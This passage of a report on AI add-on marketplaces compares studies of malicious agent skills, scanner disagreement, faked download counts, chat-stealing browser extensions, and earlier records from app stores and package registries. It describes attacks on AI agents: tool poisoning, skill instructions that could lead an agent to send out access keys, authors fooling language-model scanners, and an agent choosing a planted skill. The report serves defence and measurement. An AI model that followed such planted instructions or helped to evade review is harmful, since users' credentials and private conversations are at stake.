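For *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the earlier one, collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces in January 2026. They used pattern matching to pick 4,287 for closer study, then ran each in a closed container stocked with fake passwords and keys and recorded what it read and which servers it contacted. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 skills that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. The marketplaces removed all 157.

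The true number of malicious add-ons is higher than the confirmed count, by an unknown amount. Each test run was limited to 60 seconds, and some attacks wait longer. When Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which would mean about 80 more among all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2% contained code that hadn't activated during the test, so its purpose is unknown. If one in ten such candidates across all 4,130 were malicious, the total would more than triple.

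Of the 157 malicious skills, 136 were on skillsmp.com, where 0.19% of skills were malicious, compared with 0.08% on skills.rest. According to *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), which compares the checks that marketplaces publish, skillsmp.com publishes no safety results for its skills.

Two other studies found somewhat higher rates. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills from seven registries. Its detector flagged 620, and the researchers read each one and judged 400 malicious, about 0.27% of the collection. *ClawdPwned*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, covered only ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, and rated 49 of 2,556 skills (1.9%) likely malicious.

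| Study | Skills examined | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 from two marketplaces | Any of 14 risky patterns, judged by software | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from the same two marketplaces | Harmful behaviour in a test run, confirmed by two reviewers | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 from seven registries | Skills that software flagged and reviewers confirmed | 0.27% |
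| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 from ClawHub | Skills judged likely malicious against a standard list of AI risks | 1.9% |

The rates in the first two rows differ by a factor of about 160, although the skills came from the same two sites within about a month of each other. Reports that a quarter of skills are dangerous and that fewer than two in a thousand are malicious can both be right.

ClawHub looks worse than the other marketplaces, possibly because more of its skills contain code. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, found scripts in 44.1% of ClawHub's skills and in 11.8% to 15.7% of those from other sources.

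### Why the counts for ClawHub differ so much

Counts of malicious skills on ClawHub range from 49 to 1,184. Most of the larger numbers describe ClawHavoc, a wave of malicious uploads that the security company Koi Security disclosed on 1 February 2026. Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and a later scan found 824 among more than 10,700. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, credits the later scan to Bitdefender, while *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Koi.

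SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills* attributes the highest figure, 1,184, to the Chinese security firm Antiy. *ASTELD* presents it as a later total, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) dates it to 5 February, four days after Koi's announcement.

The totals differ partly because of timing. ClawHub and the attack were both growing fast, and OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) was updated on two successive days because new malicious skills kept arriving. Marketplaces also remove skills, so counting every upload from a bad account gives a larger number than counting only the skills still listed. This may explain how the largest total appeared so early.

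Copies inflate the numbers too. The 1,184 skills came from twelve accounts, and one account had published 677 of them. *ASTELD* attributes 354 to a single account. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), from Snyk, counts the same malicious skill again each time someone republishes it under a new name. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes a collection of 703 malicious ClawHub skills and concludes that it reflects a few large campaigns. Uploading one malicious skill under 300 names makes people more likely to come across it, but all 300 copies come from one attacker.

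Snyk's results depend heavily on the method used. Its researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand and said they hadn't had time to review everything their detectors flagged. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, the company's analysis of 3,984 skills found critical flaws in 13.4% and at least one flaw of any severity in 36.82%. The second share equals 1,467 skills, the number of "malicious payloads" in the title of Snyk's announcement, but it includes skills with mistakes such as an access key left in the code.

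Researchers also disagree about who an add-on must harm to count as unsafe. *ClawdPwned* lists a skill that steals credit-card details alongside one that helps its user rig votes on Reddit. The second is a tool for abuse, but it does what the person who installs it wants. ClawHub labelled a browser-automation skill malicious because the skill promoted bypassing CAPTCHAs and bot detection.

### Three scanners and one marketplace

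Koc and colleagues tested whether three scanners flag the same skills, as they would if malicious skills had an obvious signature. They used 67,453 skills public on ClawHub on 31 May 2026. The first scanner, VirusTotal, checks a skill's files against the verdicts of about seventy antivirus engines. The second, which they call static analysis, looks for dangerous code and exposed passwords. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, uses a language model to judge whether a skill's instructions claim more power than the task needs.

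VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of the skills, static analysis 6.57% and SkillSpector 48.71%. In total, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, 81.9% of which were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total. If they had flagged skills independently, all three would have flagged about 167 of the same skills by chance, so they share some signal, though not much.

ClawHub combines the scanners' results with information about a skill's origin and history, and a language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, gives a final verdict.

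| ClawHub's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static analysis flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different things. Antivirus engines recognise known malware in files, while SkillSpector flags skills that request too much access. The bottom row fits this explanation. One skill with the highest possible SkillSpector score openly copies the user's meeting notes to local files. The score reflects access the user grants, so it was reasonable for ClawHub to pass the skill as clean.

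Even if the scanners specialise, their flags may not be useful. SkillSpector flagged nearly half the marketplace, and users learn very little from a warning that common. Koc works for the OpenClaw Foundation and several co-authors work for NVIDIA, so they have reasons to prefer specialisation to the simpler explanation that some scanners are poor. Their data can't show which explanation is right, because no person checked the labels in this release. They say the dataset isn't an estimate of how many skills are malicious, so the 206 isn't one either.

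Holzbauer and colleagues found the same disagreement in a set of 238,180 different skills from ClawHub, Skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. The marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. On Skills.sh, five scanners had all examined the same 27,111 skills. Together they flagged 8,402, but all five agreed on only 33 of those.

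### Why most alarms are false

Even a good scanner can produce mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a hypothetical marketplace has 50,000 skills, 2% of them malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of the malicious skills but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 900 malicious skills and 2,450 harmless ones.

The scanner catches 900 of the 1,000 malicious skills and misses 100. It also flags 2,450 of the 49,000 harmless skills, so 900 of its 3,350 flags, or 27%, are correct. The second column below repeats the calculation for a marketplace where 0.2% of skills are malicious, which is closer to the rates that Liu and colleagues and *MalSkills* report.

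| Invented marketplace of 50,000 skills | 2% malicious | 0.2% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 2,450 | 2,495 |
| All flags | 3,350 | 2,585 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 3.5% |
| Malicious skills that pass | 100 | 10 |

The scanner is equally good in both columns. In the second, a reviewer would have to read about 29 flagged skills to find one that is malicious, and an author whose skill is flagged is almost certainly innocent. The scan is still useful. In the first column, a skill has a 2% chance of being malicious before the scan and about a 0.2% chance after passing it. But a user who takes a pass as proof of safety will sometimes be wrong, because 100 malicious skills still pass.

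Adding a second scanner can reduce either the number of malicious skills missed or the number of harmless skills blocked, but not both at once. Suppose the second scanner is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If the marketplace blocks only skills that both scanners flag, 87% of the skills it blocks are malicious, but 190 malicious skills get through. If it blocks skills that either scanner flags, only 10 malicious skills get through, but it also blocks nearly 4,800 harmless ones. Real scanners make some of the same mistakes, so the gains would be smaller.

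Security scanners sometimes miss malicious skills. JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* describes a ClawHub skill called omnicogg, which could download further code and steal passwords. One outside scanner cleared it, and ClawHub's own scanner gave it a low severity rating. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two malicious skills for users of the trading site TradingView, which one account had published on 17 May 2026. ClawHub labelled one "Pass" and the other "Review".

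To reduce false alarms, Holzbauer and colleagues checked flagged skills in context, because a script that reads passwords is alarming on its own but normal in a password manager. They took a random sample of skills that two scanners had rated as serious risks and had a language model compare each with the rest of its GitHub repository. Of 2,887 cases, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two researchers then read 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them harmless.

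This is good evidence that most flags are false, but 0.52% probably underestimates the real danger. The sample left out ClawHub, where most of the known attacks took place, because its skills have no GitHub repository to compare with. The model received only short extracts of each project. The 15 are cases where the repository itself looked bad, so the count would miss a harmful skill in a respectable-looking project, as Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge.

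Some skills are unsafe in a way that scanning their files can't reveal. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory list skills but fetch them from GitHub. If an author changes account names, a stranger may be able to register the old name and put new files at the old address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven repositories vulnerable to this kind of takeover, one of them with 2,032 downloads. The researchers registered the account names to keep attackers out.

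### How many are imitations

Imitations are harder to count than malicious skills, because imitation depends on what a reader would assume. Copying alone doesn't prove it. Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded 296,389 skills from their four sources, and about 58,000 were exact copies of a skill they already had. Most of these are probably the same GitHub project listed in several places, since the marketplaces largely index GitHub. A deceptive imitation is more likely to have a familiar name and different contents, so a search for identical files will miss it.

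Impersonation was common among the malicious skills that researchers have found. Liu and colleagues, who give the clearest figure, attribute 54.1% (about 85) of their 157 malicious skills to one actor that used a template to impersonate brands. The ClawHavoc attackers also gave skills names that resembled popular legitimate ones, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*.

These researchers looked for harmful skills first and then noticed their names, so we can't conclude from their work that most imitations are malicious. Finding out would require collecting every skill that presents itself as Anthropic's or OpenAI's, checking who published each, and then testing what they do. The borrowed brand may also be unrelated to AI, as with the malicious "Yahoo Finance" skill.

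Many harmful skills don't use a known brand's name. Liu and colleagues found one called "math-calculator" that gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer, and one called "email" that secretly copied every message to an outsider. They also found no relationship between the length of a skill's instructions and its number of harmful features.

### Custom GPTs, MCP servers and shared prompts

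There is less evidence about other add-ons. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 755,297 custom GPTs in which 2,051, or about 0.27%, broke OpenAI's policies, for example by leaking private data or producing harmful content. The percentage of malicious skills in *MalSkills* is the same, but the two figures measure different things. A GPT that writes forbidden content may not harm its user, and it can't search the user's computer for passwords as a skill can, because it runs on OpenAI's servers.

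*Agent Skills in the Wild* cites early research that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the MCP servers studied and *tool poisoning*, or hidden instructions to the model in a tool's description, in 5.5%. Tool poisoning is more worrying because it is less likely to be accidental. But MCP servers often run on their operators' own machines, where outsiders can't read the code, so a scan of published servers covers only part of the risk.

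Shared prompts are the hardest to count because people copy them from forums, videos and messages, which a survey of any one prompt marketplace would miss. A prompt also has no script that researchers could run in a container, so they would have to watch what an assistant does with it, which can change with the model.

### Buying popularity for nothing

Users have little time to check add-ons and often look at what other people chose. One student interviewed about custom GPTs picked only those with at least 1,000 conversations. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly showed that such counts can be unreliable.

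O'Reilly published a skill on ClawHub, then called ClawdHub, that promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. In an interview for The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot*, O'Reilly describes raising its download count to over 4,000 by sending the same request in a loop. The site didn't limit requests or check for repeat downloads by the same person. The skill rose to the top of the charts, and developers in seven countries downloaded it. When it ran, a message told them they had been harmlessly hacked, O'Reilly explained in 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*.

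O'Reilly later replaced the skill with a version that does nothing. In the new version's text, *What Would Elon Do?*, O'Reilly (under the handle theonejvo) writes that the original only sent an anonymous signal to count how often it ran, and warns readers, "Don't trust download counts or stars". MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes the demonstration as achieving more than 4,000 downloads in an hour. This wording is easy to misread because those downloads were fake, and the number of real downloads was presumably much smaller.

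ClawHub then limited repeated requests, but *Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, explains that anyone could still call a function over the internet that added to the download count without any checks. Silverfort published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars and requested more than 20,000 false downloads, which moved the skill to first place in its category. The skill ran about 3,900 times in six days, in over 50 cities, and sent Silverfort each user's name and network domain. ClawHub's developers closed the gap within a day of Silverfort's report in March 2026.

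Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent picked the planted one and explained that it had the highest score, which ClawHub calculates partly from downloads. A faked download count can therefore influence an agent's choice even if the agent never sees the web page.

The two demonstrations had no comparison group, so they don't show how many people would have installed the same skill if its count had been honest. Some people would have found an Outlook skill anyway because it is useful. The 3,900 is also a count of runs, and one agent could account for many of them.

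*Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2026) describes two experiments, each with a comparison group, on whether newly listed Python packages get more real downloads when they look more popular. In the first, the researchers picked 100 of 622 packages at random and arranged for people to star them on GitHub, a public mark of approval. They also bought 50 stars each for 25 of these packages. The typical package gained 20 stars, or 69 with the bought ones. In the second, they downloaded random packages repeatedly, which raised the typical download count from about 20 to 100. Real downloads did not detectably change in either experiment over the following months.

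The size of the manipulations may explain why the results differ. Shen and colleagues kept theirs small so that the packages would not appear on GitHub's list of trending projects. O'Reilly and Silverfort used far larger numbers, which moved their skills to the top of the page. Perhaps people choose what they see first, rather than reasoning that a popular package must be safe. If so, a marketplace could reduce the danger by ranking on something harder to fake, whether or not it displays the count. Shen and colleagues also caution that their experiments were too small to detect a handful of extra installations, and a single one inside a large company could be enough for an attacker.

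Faked download counts also affect the measurements. JFrog reports that omnicogg had more than 5,000 downloads after 19 days, but researchers have twice shown that outsiders could fake downloads on that marketplace. The downloads might therefore have come from 5,000 victims or from a single attacker's script.

### Listings, installations and reasons

A count of malicious skills measures supply, but a user's risk depends on which skills people install. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious. If 99% of installations go to 1,000 popular skills that are all safe, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 9,000, only about one installation in 9,000 is malicious, even though one skill in 100 is. If an attacker then fakes the popularity of one malicious skill to push it to the top of the charts, and it gets 1% of installations, the risk rises about ninetyfold while the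 number of malicious skills stays the same.

Real installations seem to be concentrated in a small share of skills. Of the 62,219 Skills.sh skills that Holzbauer and colleagues examined in one comparison, only 755 had more than 1,000 installs.

These studies also provide little evidence about the places where a provider's name is most prominent. Liu and colleagues excluded official collections from their sample, and ClawHub belongs to the OpenClaw project. ClawHub's users may trust OpenClaw, the marketplace, or their agent's model, which can come from any of several companies. ClawHub's rates shouldn't be applied to Anthropic's own directory, which has different checks and publishers.

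None of the scans recorded why people installed add-ons. Silverfort knew the user name and network domain of the people whose agents ran its skill, but not whether they chose it for the word "Outlook", its first place in the list or its 20,000 downloads, or whether an agent chose it for them.

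## The record of app stores, browser extensions and package registries

Marketplaces for skills are about a year old, too young to show which checks work over time. Phone apps, browser extensions, voice apps and code packages have a much longer record, and their distributors chose different checks. Apple reviews every app before it goes on sale. Google reviews Chrome extensions and requires developers to declare the access each one requests. Amazon approved Alexa skills without checking who published them, and the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages let almost anyone publish immediately.

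### App stores and central review

Apple rejected over 2 million of the more than 9.1 million submissions it evaluated in 2025, according to its *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). It turned down more than 443,000 for privacy violations and more than 371,000 because they copied other apps, were spam or misled users. Google reports that in the same year it kept over 1.75 million apps that broke its policies off its Play store and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts.

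These figures include only what the companies caught, and both companies have an interest in showing that their stores are safe. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* notes that developers may submit an app several times before Apple approves it, so 371,000 rejections represent fewer than 371,000 bad apps. The same report groups copycats with spam and apps that do very little in a "Design" category, so it is impossible to tell how many were imitations.

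Apple's most useful figure for judging AI add-ons is its count of apps that changed after review to commit fraud. In 2025, it removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as something harmless, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and then changed in this way. The count doesn't include any that Apple has yet to find.

Apple also polices ratings and chart rankings. In 2025 it blocked close to 195 million fraudulent ratings and reviews and kept about 11,500 apps off its charts. In early 2026, by contrast, one person pushed a skill to the top of ClawHub's charts by repeating a download request.

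### The apps that called themselves ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a website in November 2022 and did not release an iPhone app until May 2023. People who searched the App Store in between found only other companies' apps. Several had "Chat" and "GPT" in their names, and some charged a weekly subscription for answers that were free on OpenAI's website. Security researchers call such overpriced apps *fleeceware*.

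App review is badly suited to stopping these apps. Many were wrappers that passed questions to an OpenAI model, so a reviewer who opened one would have seen it work as described. The store also displayed the real developer's name. Buyers lost money because of the price, and in some cases because they thought they were paying OpenAI. Others presumably knew the app was a wrapper and paid for the convenience of having it on their phone. Sales figures don't show how many buyers were in each group.

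The older app store record is direct evidence about AI add-ons because wrapper apps are sold in the same stores. It also suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on app review, which is for a provider to release its own app early so that people searching for it can choose the official one.

### Notarisation and developer verification

Apple has looser requirements for Mac programs downloaded from outside its store. The developer signs the program with a certificate from Apple and uploads it to Apple's notary service, which automatically scans it for malware and signing errors. If the scan finds no problems, Apple issues a ticket, and macOS checks for it when the user first opens the program. This process, called *notarisation*, doesn't assess the program's quality, whether its price is fair or whether it imitates another product. Since 2024, Apple has required a version of notarisation that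 includes some human review for iPhone apps from alternative marketplaces in the European Union.

Apple can enforce these rules because it controls the operating system. In May 2026, it reported blocking 2.9 million attempts over the previous month to install or open apps distributed illicitly outside its store and approved marketplaces.

Android has always let people install apps from outside the official store, which is known as *sideloading*. Google is starting to require developers to verify their identity and register their apps, or the apps lose the normal installation process on certified Android devices. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from participating stores. According to *Android developer verification will reach every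 install source* (Pogorelec, 2026), the worldwide rollout starts in January 2027 with seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, and extends over several months to every source of apps.

There are two ways around the full requirement. Students and hobbyists can open an account without paying a fee or showing government ID, and can then share their apps with up to 50 devices. Experienced users can install unregistered apps through what Google calls an "advanced flow". *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) reports that this takes many steps, including a 24-hour wait. The delay makes it harder for a scammer on the phone to rush someone into installing an app.

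Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rules, is wrong to warn that Google will block every unregistered app "with no opt-out", because the advanced flow provides one. Its objection that developers must pay Google and hand over ID is stronger, since they must do both to reach more than 50 devices by the ordinary route. This affects a small part of the market, because registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs.

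Google's *Android developer verification* justifies the rules with an analysis that found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. This is weak evidence that identity checks reduce malware, because apps on Play also go through review, and people who distribute malware have good reason to avoid a store that looks for it. Google could get better evidence from the rollout by comparing malware in the first four countries with malware in similar countries where the rules start later.

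AI providers are in a weaker position than either company. Anthropic decides what Claude Code will load, but a skill it refused would still run in other companies' agents.

### Browser extensions: review with permissions

A browser extension is more like a skill or plugin than a phone app is, because it works inside a program the user already relies on and can see much of what happens there. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) explains how Chrome limits extensions. Each one has a *manifest*, a file that lists the browser functions it needs and the websites it can run on, and Chrome shows users these permissions at installation. Under the newest rules, Manifest V3, an extension must also contain all the code it runs, so it can't later fetch code from a server that Google hasn't reviewed.

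Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, measured how well the review worked before those rules fully applied. They collected data from the Chrome Web Store every day from March 2020 to March 2024, covering 366,617 extensions. They also collected the labels that Google attaches to extensions it takes down, which identify extensions that Google had made available and later judged unacceptable.

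By the end, 52% of the extensions were no longer in the store. Google had taken down 79% of those, or about four in ten of all the extensions collected.

| Google's reason for the takedown | Median time in the store |
|---|---|
| Malware | 282 days |
| Minor policy violation | 443 days |
| Policy violation | 743 days |

Many of the extensions behind these long delays were harmless. In the largest groups of near-identical extensions that Moreno and colleagues inspected, 83% of the extensions showed a wallpaper whenever the user opened a new tab. Google did not prohibit such repetitive extensions until June 2021. An extension from 2019 that Google removed under that policy did not violate it when it was published, so the medians for policy violations overstate how slow the review was.

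Google's malware label for browser extensions can be inconsistent. Two groups of wallpaper extensions contained hundreds that Google had labelled as malware and many more that it had labelled as policy violations. Researchers who examined a random subset found no meaningful difference in behaviour between the two categories.

The clearest failure involved copies. Of the extensions that broke the rules, 86% were identical or extremely similar to something Google had already taken down. At the end of the study, 17,021 of these copies were still in the store, 11% of them from publishers Google had caught before. The researchers confirmed violations by hand in only 180 cases, so the total is an estimate based on similarity. Skill marketplaces face the same problem. The ClawHavoc attackers uploaded hundreds of similar skills from a few accounts.

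The study also gives reason to doubt that antivirus engines are a reliable check on add-ons. Moreno and colleagues searched VirusTotal, one of the services ClawHub uses to scan skills, for the 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled as malware. VirusTotal had no record of 95% of them, which shows only that nobody had submitted the files. Another 3% were on record with no detections, and engines had flagged 1%, so the engines missed most of the Google-labelled malware they had scanned.

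### Extensions that changed after people trusted them

Permissions and review both apply to the version a user first installs. The owner of The Great Suspender, a popular Chrome extension, sold it to a new developer, who added malicious code in an update. Seetharam and colleagues also describe a 2024 attack in which criminals tricked developers into giving up their store accounts and used the accounts to send harmful updates to existing users.

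Two cases from 2026 involve extensions with good reputations. *Experts get Google, Microsoft to pull trusted ModHeader* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in July Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, which had 1.6 million installations, after researchers found that it could collect data about the websites people visited. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* reports that in September the security company Socket identified 19 malicious extensions, some of them popular, that had stolen cryptocurrency from 80,000 users.

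Users of these extensions trusted a product that had worked well for them, and Google's name may have had little to do with that trust. An extension keeps its good reviews and high installation count when its owner changes, so the new owner benefits from trust the previous owner earned. Plugins that update automatically carry the same risk, since a plugin's maker can sell the account or lose control of it.

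### AI names on extensions that collect chats

To find criminals exploiting interest in AI, Seetharam and colleagues collected 5,551 Chrome extensions published between 1 January and 15 September 2025 with AI-related words in their names or descriptions. They found 154 malicious extensions (2.8% of the sample) that nobody had reported before. The true rate could be higher, because their method finds only some kinds of malicious behaviour.

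They added 187 malicious extensions that others had already disclosed, for a total of 341, and classed 29 as AI-themed. That is surprisingly few, since all 154 new finds had AI keywords, but presumably many extensions mention AI only in passing. More than half the names in the published list of AI-themed extensions include an AI company or product, as in "Claude search", "Perplexity search" and "GPT 4 Summary with OpenAI". The list contains only harmful extensions, so it doesn't show what share of the extensions that borrow an AI name are harmful.

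Two extensions that stole people's conversations borrowed trust from the AI brands in their names and from a legitimate extension they copied. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes "Chat GPT for Chrome with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet & DeepSeek AI", which had over 600,000 users, and "AI Sidebar with Deepseek, ChatGPT, Claude and more", which had over 300,000. Like the original, made by a company called AITOPIA, both opened a chat panel beside any web page. They also read the user's conversations on the ChatGPT and DeepSeek websites and sent them to an outside server every 30 minutes, along with the addresses of all open tabs. When a user uninstalled one, it opened the store page of the other.

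Permission requests didn't help users much in spotting the copies. A chat panel that works on any page needs permission to read any page, so the copies asked for the same access an honest version would have needed. They also asked users to agree to the collection of "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data", a description that would have deceived even a careful reader.

Google had also given the first extension its "Featured" badge, which, according to the store, marks extensions that follow recommended practices. OX Security reported both extensions on 29 December 2025. The next day, both were still available and the first still had its badge. SecurityWeek later reported that they were no longer in the store.

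A larger case involved privacy and security extensions with no AI name, including Urban VPN Proxy and an ad blocker. Koi found that eight listings in the Chrome and Edge stores, with over 8 million users in total, collected conversations with AI assistants. Seven of the eight had a "Featured" badge. The publisher added the collection in July 2025 through an automatic update, according to The Decoder, and it continued even when users switched the VPN off. In July 2026, 24 Канал's *Шпион в браузере* ("Spy in the Browser") reported that an extension called Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain, with about 100,000 users, had taken chats from nine AI platforms.

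In the first case, the names of OpenAI's and Anthropic's products may have attracted people to the extensions. In the second, people installed a VPN for unrelated reasons, and it collected their AI conversations. Neither case has a comparison group, so nobody can say how many of the 900,000 users installed the extensions because of the name, the badge or the useful panel. The cases show that two large stores awarded badges to extensions that collected private conversations, which is reason to treat a similar mark on an AI marketplace with caution.

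### Alexa: weak identity checks and little squatting

In the user studies described earlier, most people couldn't tell Amazon's own Alexa functions from third-party skills. Lentzsch and colleagues collected 90,194 skills from seven Alexa skill stores. Their paper, presented in February 2021, showed that a developer could publish under any company's name because Amazon did not verify the name. According to NC State's *Study Reveals Extent of Privacy Vulnerabilities With Amazon’s Alexa*, this could fool users into thinking that a trusted organisation had made the skill.

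The researchers also published a skill, waited for Amazon's approval and then changed its code to ask users for more information. Amazon couldn't prevent this by checking the submission because the changed code was on the back end. Amazon also let several skills use the same spoken phrase, so a user might open the wrong one. Of 1,146 skills that requested sensitive data, 23.3% had a missing, misleading or incomplete privacy policy.

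In *skill squatting*, someone registers a phrase that resembles or duplicates a popular skill's in order to catch its users. Lentzsch and colleagues tested several squatting techniques and found that some worked better than others, but they found no substantial abuse in the real world, despite the many openings for it.

The most likely reason is that attackers had little to gain. A deceptive Alexa skill could ask a person for a phone number or request access to an account, but the person had to cooperate. A malicious OpenClaw skill can search a computer for passwords without asking, and attackers uploaded hundreds of these skills within weeks of OpenClaw becoming popular. Weak identity checks alone therefore don't predict abuse. How much an add-on can access seems to matter at least as much.

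The problem of software changing after approval applies most directly to MCP servers that run on their operator's machines. Even if Anthropic tests such a server's tools, the operator can later change how they behave without submitting anything for review.

### Package registries: open publishing

Programmers install packages by typing a name, and on npm (the main JavaScript registry) and PyPI anyone can claim an unused name. In 2016, Nikolai Tschacher tested this weakness by uploading packages with misspelled versions of popular names to several registries. Kaplan and Qian's *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) reports around 45,000 downloads over several months.

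This is cleaner evidence than the demonstrations on ClawHub, because hardly anyone wants a misspelled package. Each download was either a mistake or an automated copy. The total is small beside the millions of downloads that popular packages receive, but even a very rare mistake produces many victims when people install packages that often.

Criminals used the same method. By August 2019, registries had removed more than 300 reported malicious packages, according to *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020), which notes that the count covers only attacks that people noticed. The paper cites a Snyk analysis in which typosquatting was the most common tactic, ahead of hijacked accounts and social engineering.

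npm responded with a rule about names. In August 2017, it reported malware in a package called crossenv, which imitated the popular cross-env. In December, it stopped accepting new names that differ from an existing one only in punctuation. The rule can't catch other misspellings, and reports of those continued. *SpellBound* (2020), a paper on defences against typosquatting, lists several from 2019.

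The table below compares four of these names, plus a case that Kaplan and Qian describe, with the packages they resemble. It uses *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into the other.

| Real package | Imitation | Edit distance | Would npm's punctuation rule block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross-env | crossenv | 1 | Yes |
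| commander | comander | 1 | No |
| browserify | browserift | 1 | No |
| lodash | loadsh | 2 | No |
| babel-loader | babel-laoder | 2 | No |

The dates are when the reports appeared, so some of the packages may be older than the rule. The list also doesn't show how many imitations npm rejected, but it does show that the rule stopped one kind of imitation and left others possible. The rule may be becoming more useful, because Bagmar and Saraf found that some coding agents miss certain names, including the hyphenless ones it blocks.

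A stricter rule would block legitimate packages. If npm refused every name within one edit of an existing package's name, it would have refused Preact, a widely used alternative to React. A registry with millions of names contains many such pairs, so a detector that relies on spelling alone raises many false alarms. *ConfuGuard* (2025) therefore also uses metadata, the published information about a package, to find confusing names that belong to attackers.

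Spelling matters less for AI add-ons because few people type a skill's name. They usually choose it from a list or let an agent choose it. Readers could also easily mistake an imitation for the original when the names are spelled very differently, as with "Official Claude PDF tools" and Anthropic's own "pdf" skill. A marketplace would catch more imitations by looking for a provider's name anywhere in the title, description or publisher field. It would then have to separate "for Claude", which tells users what they need to know about compatibility, from "by Claude", which may be false.

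### When the instructions are ordinary prose

All of these stores distribute code, which a program can search for dangerous operations. A scanner can compare the browser functions an extension calls with its manifest. If the extension doesn't request permission to read web pages, Chrome won't let it read them, whatever its author intended.

A skill consists mainly of instructions written in English. Suppose the release-notes skill contains this sentence: "Before you finish, check the project's settings and include anything relevant in the report to the maintainers." One agent might read a version number and mention it in the notes, while another might open the file where the programmer keeps access keys and send its contents to the address the skill gives for the maintainers. The sentence contains no suspicious command, and an honest author could have written it carelessly.

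To judge that sentence, a scanner has to predict what an agent will do with it. Zhuang and colleagues found that the same malicious skills succeeded far more often with some models than with others, so a reviewer who tests a skill with a cautious model could approve one that successfully attacks users of another. App reviewers have this problem to a lesser degree, because an app behaves much the same way on two phones of the same kind.

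Skill marketplaces can't adopt Chrome's strictest rule for extensions. Manifest V3 forbids an extension from building text while it runs and then executing that text as code, because reviewers could not have seen the code in advance. Coding agents work by turning text into commands, so a marketplace can't prohibit this without prohibiting skills. It could prohibit skills from fetching further instructions from the internet, so that agents would at least follow the same text that reviewers read.

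A language model can read and judge a skill's prose, as ClawHub's scanners do, but the skill's author can also write text to influence the model. Xie and colleagues showed that a favourable review can lead a model to accept a harmful skill, and an author can put similar reassurance into the skill itself.

Copies are harder to find among skills than among extensions. Moreno and colleagues could match republished extensions because the code called the same functions, even when the publisher changed the name and description. A skill's author can ask a model to reword a malicious instruction a hundred times at almost no cost, and the versions may have few phrases in common. Comparing what the skills do when an agent runs them would work better, though it takes more time and can miss behaviour that starts late.

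Limits on the agent itself avoid the problem of interpretation because they apply to an action regardless of the wording that led to it. An agent in a closed environment with no access to the programmer's keys can't send them anywhere. Wang and colleagues tried the strictest usable settings on existing agents and found that they enforce such limits unevenly.

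## Incidents in which a trusted AI name carried malware

To get people to install harmful add-ons, attackers in 2026 used the names of well-known AI products, listings in busy marketplaces, a provider's own web address, names that the rightful owners hadn't registered, and records of harmless behaviour that the attackers had built up.

Security companies that sell protection against these attacks found most of them. Their descriptions of the malware are fairly reliable, because competitors can examine the same files. Their explanations of why people installed it are weaker, because they usually count installations without knowing how many people saw the add-on and didn't install it, and their reports don't draw on interviews with victims. The incidents therefore show which disguises attackers chose, but don't directly show how well each one worked.

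### Anthropic's own extension, altered on the way to users

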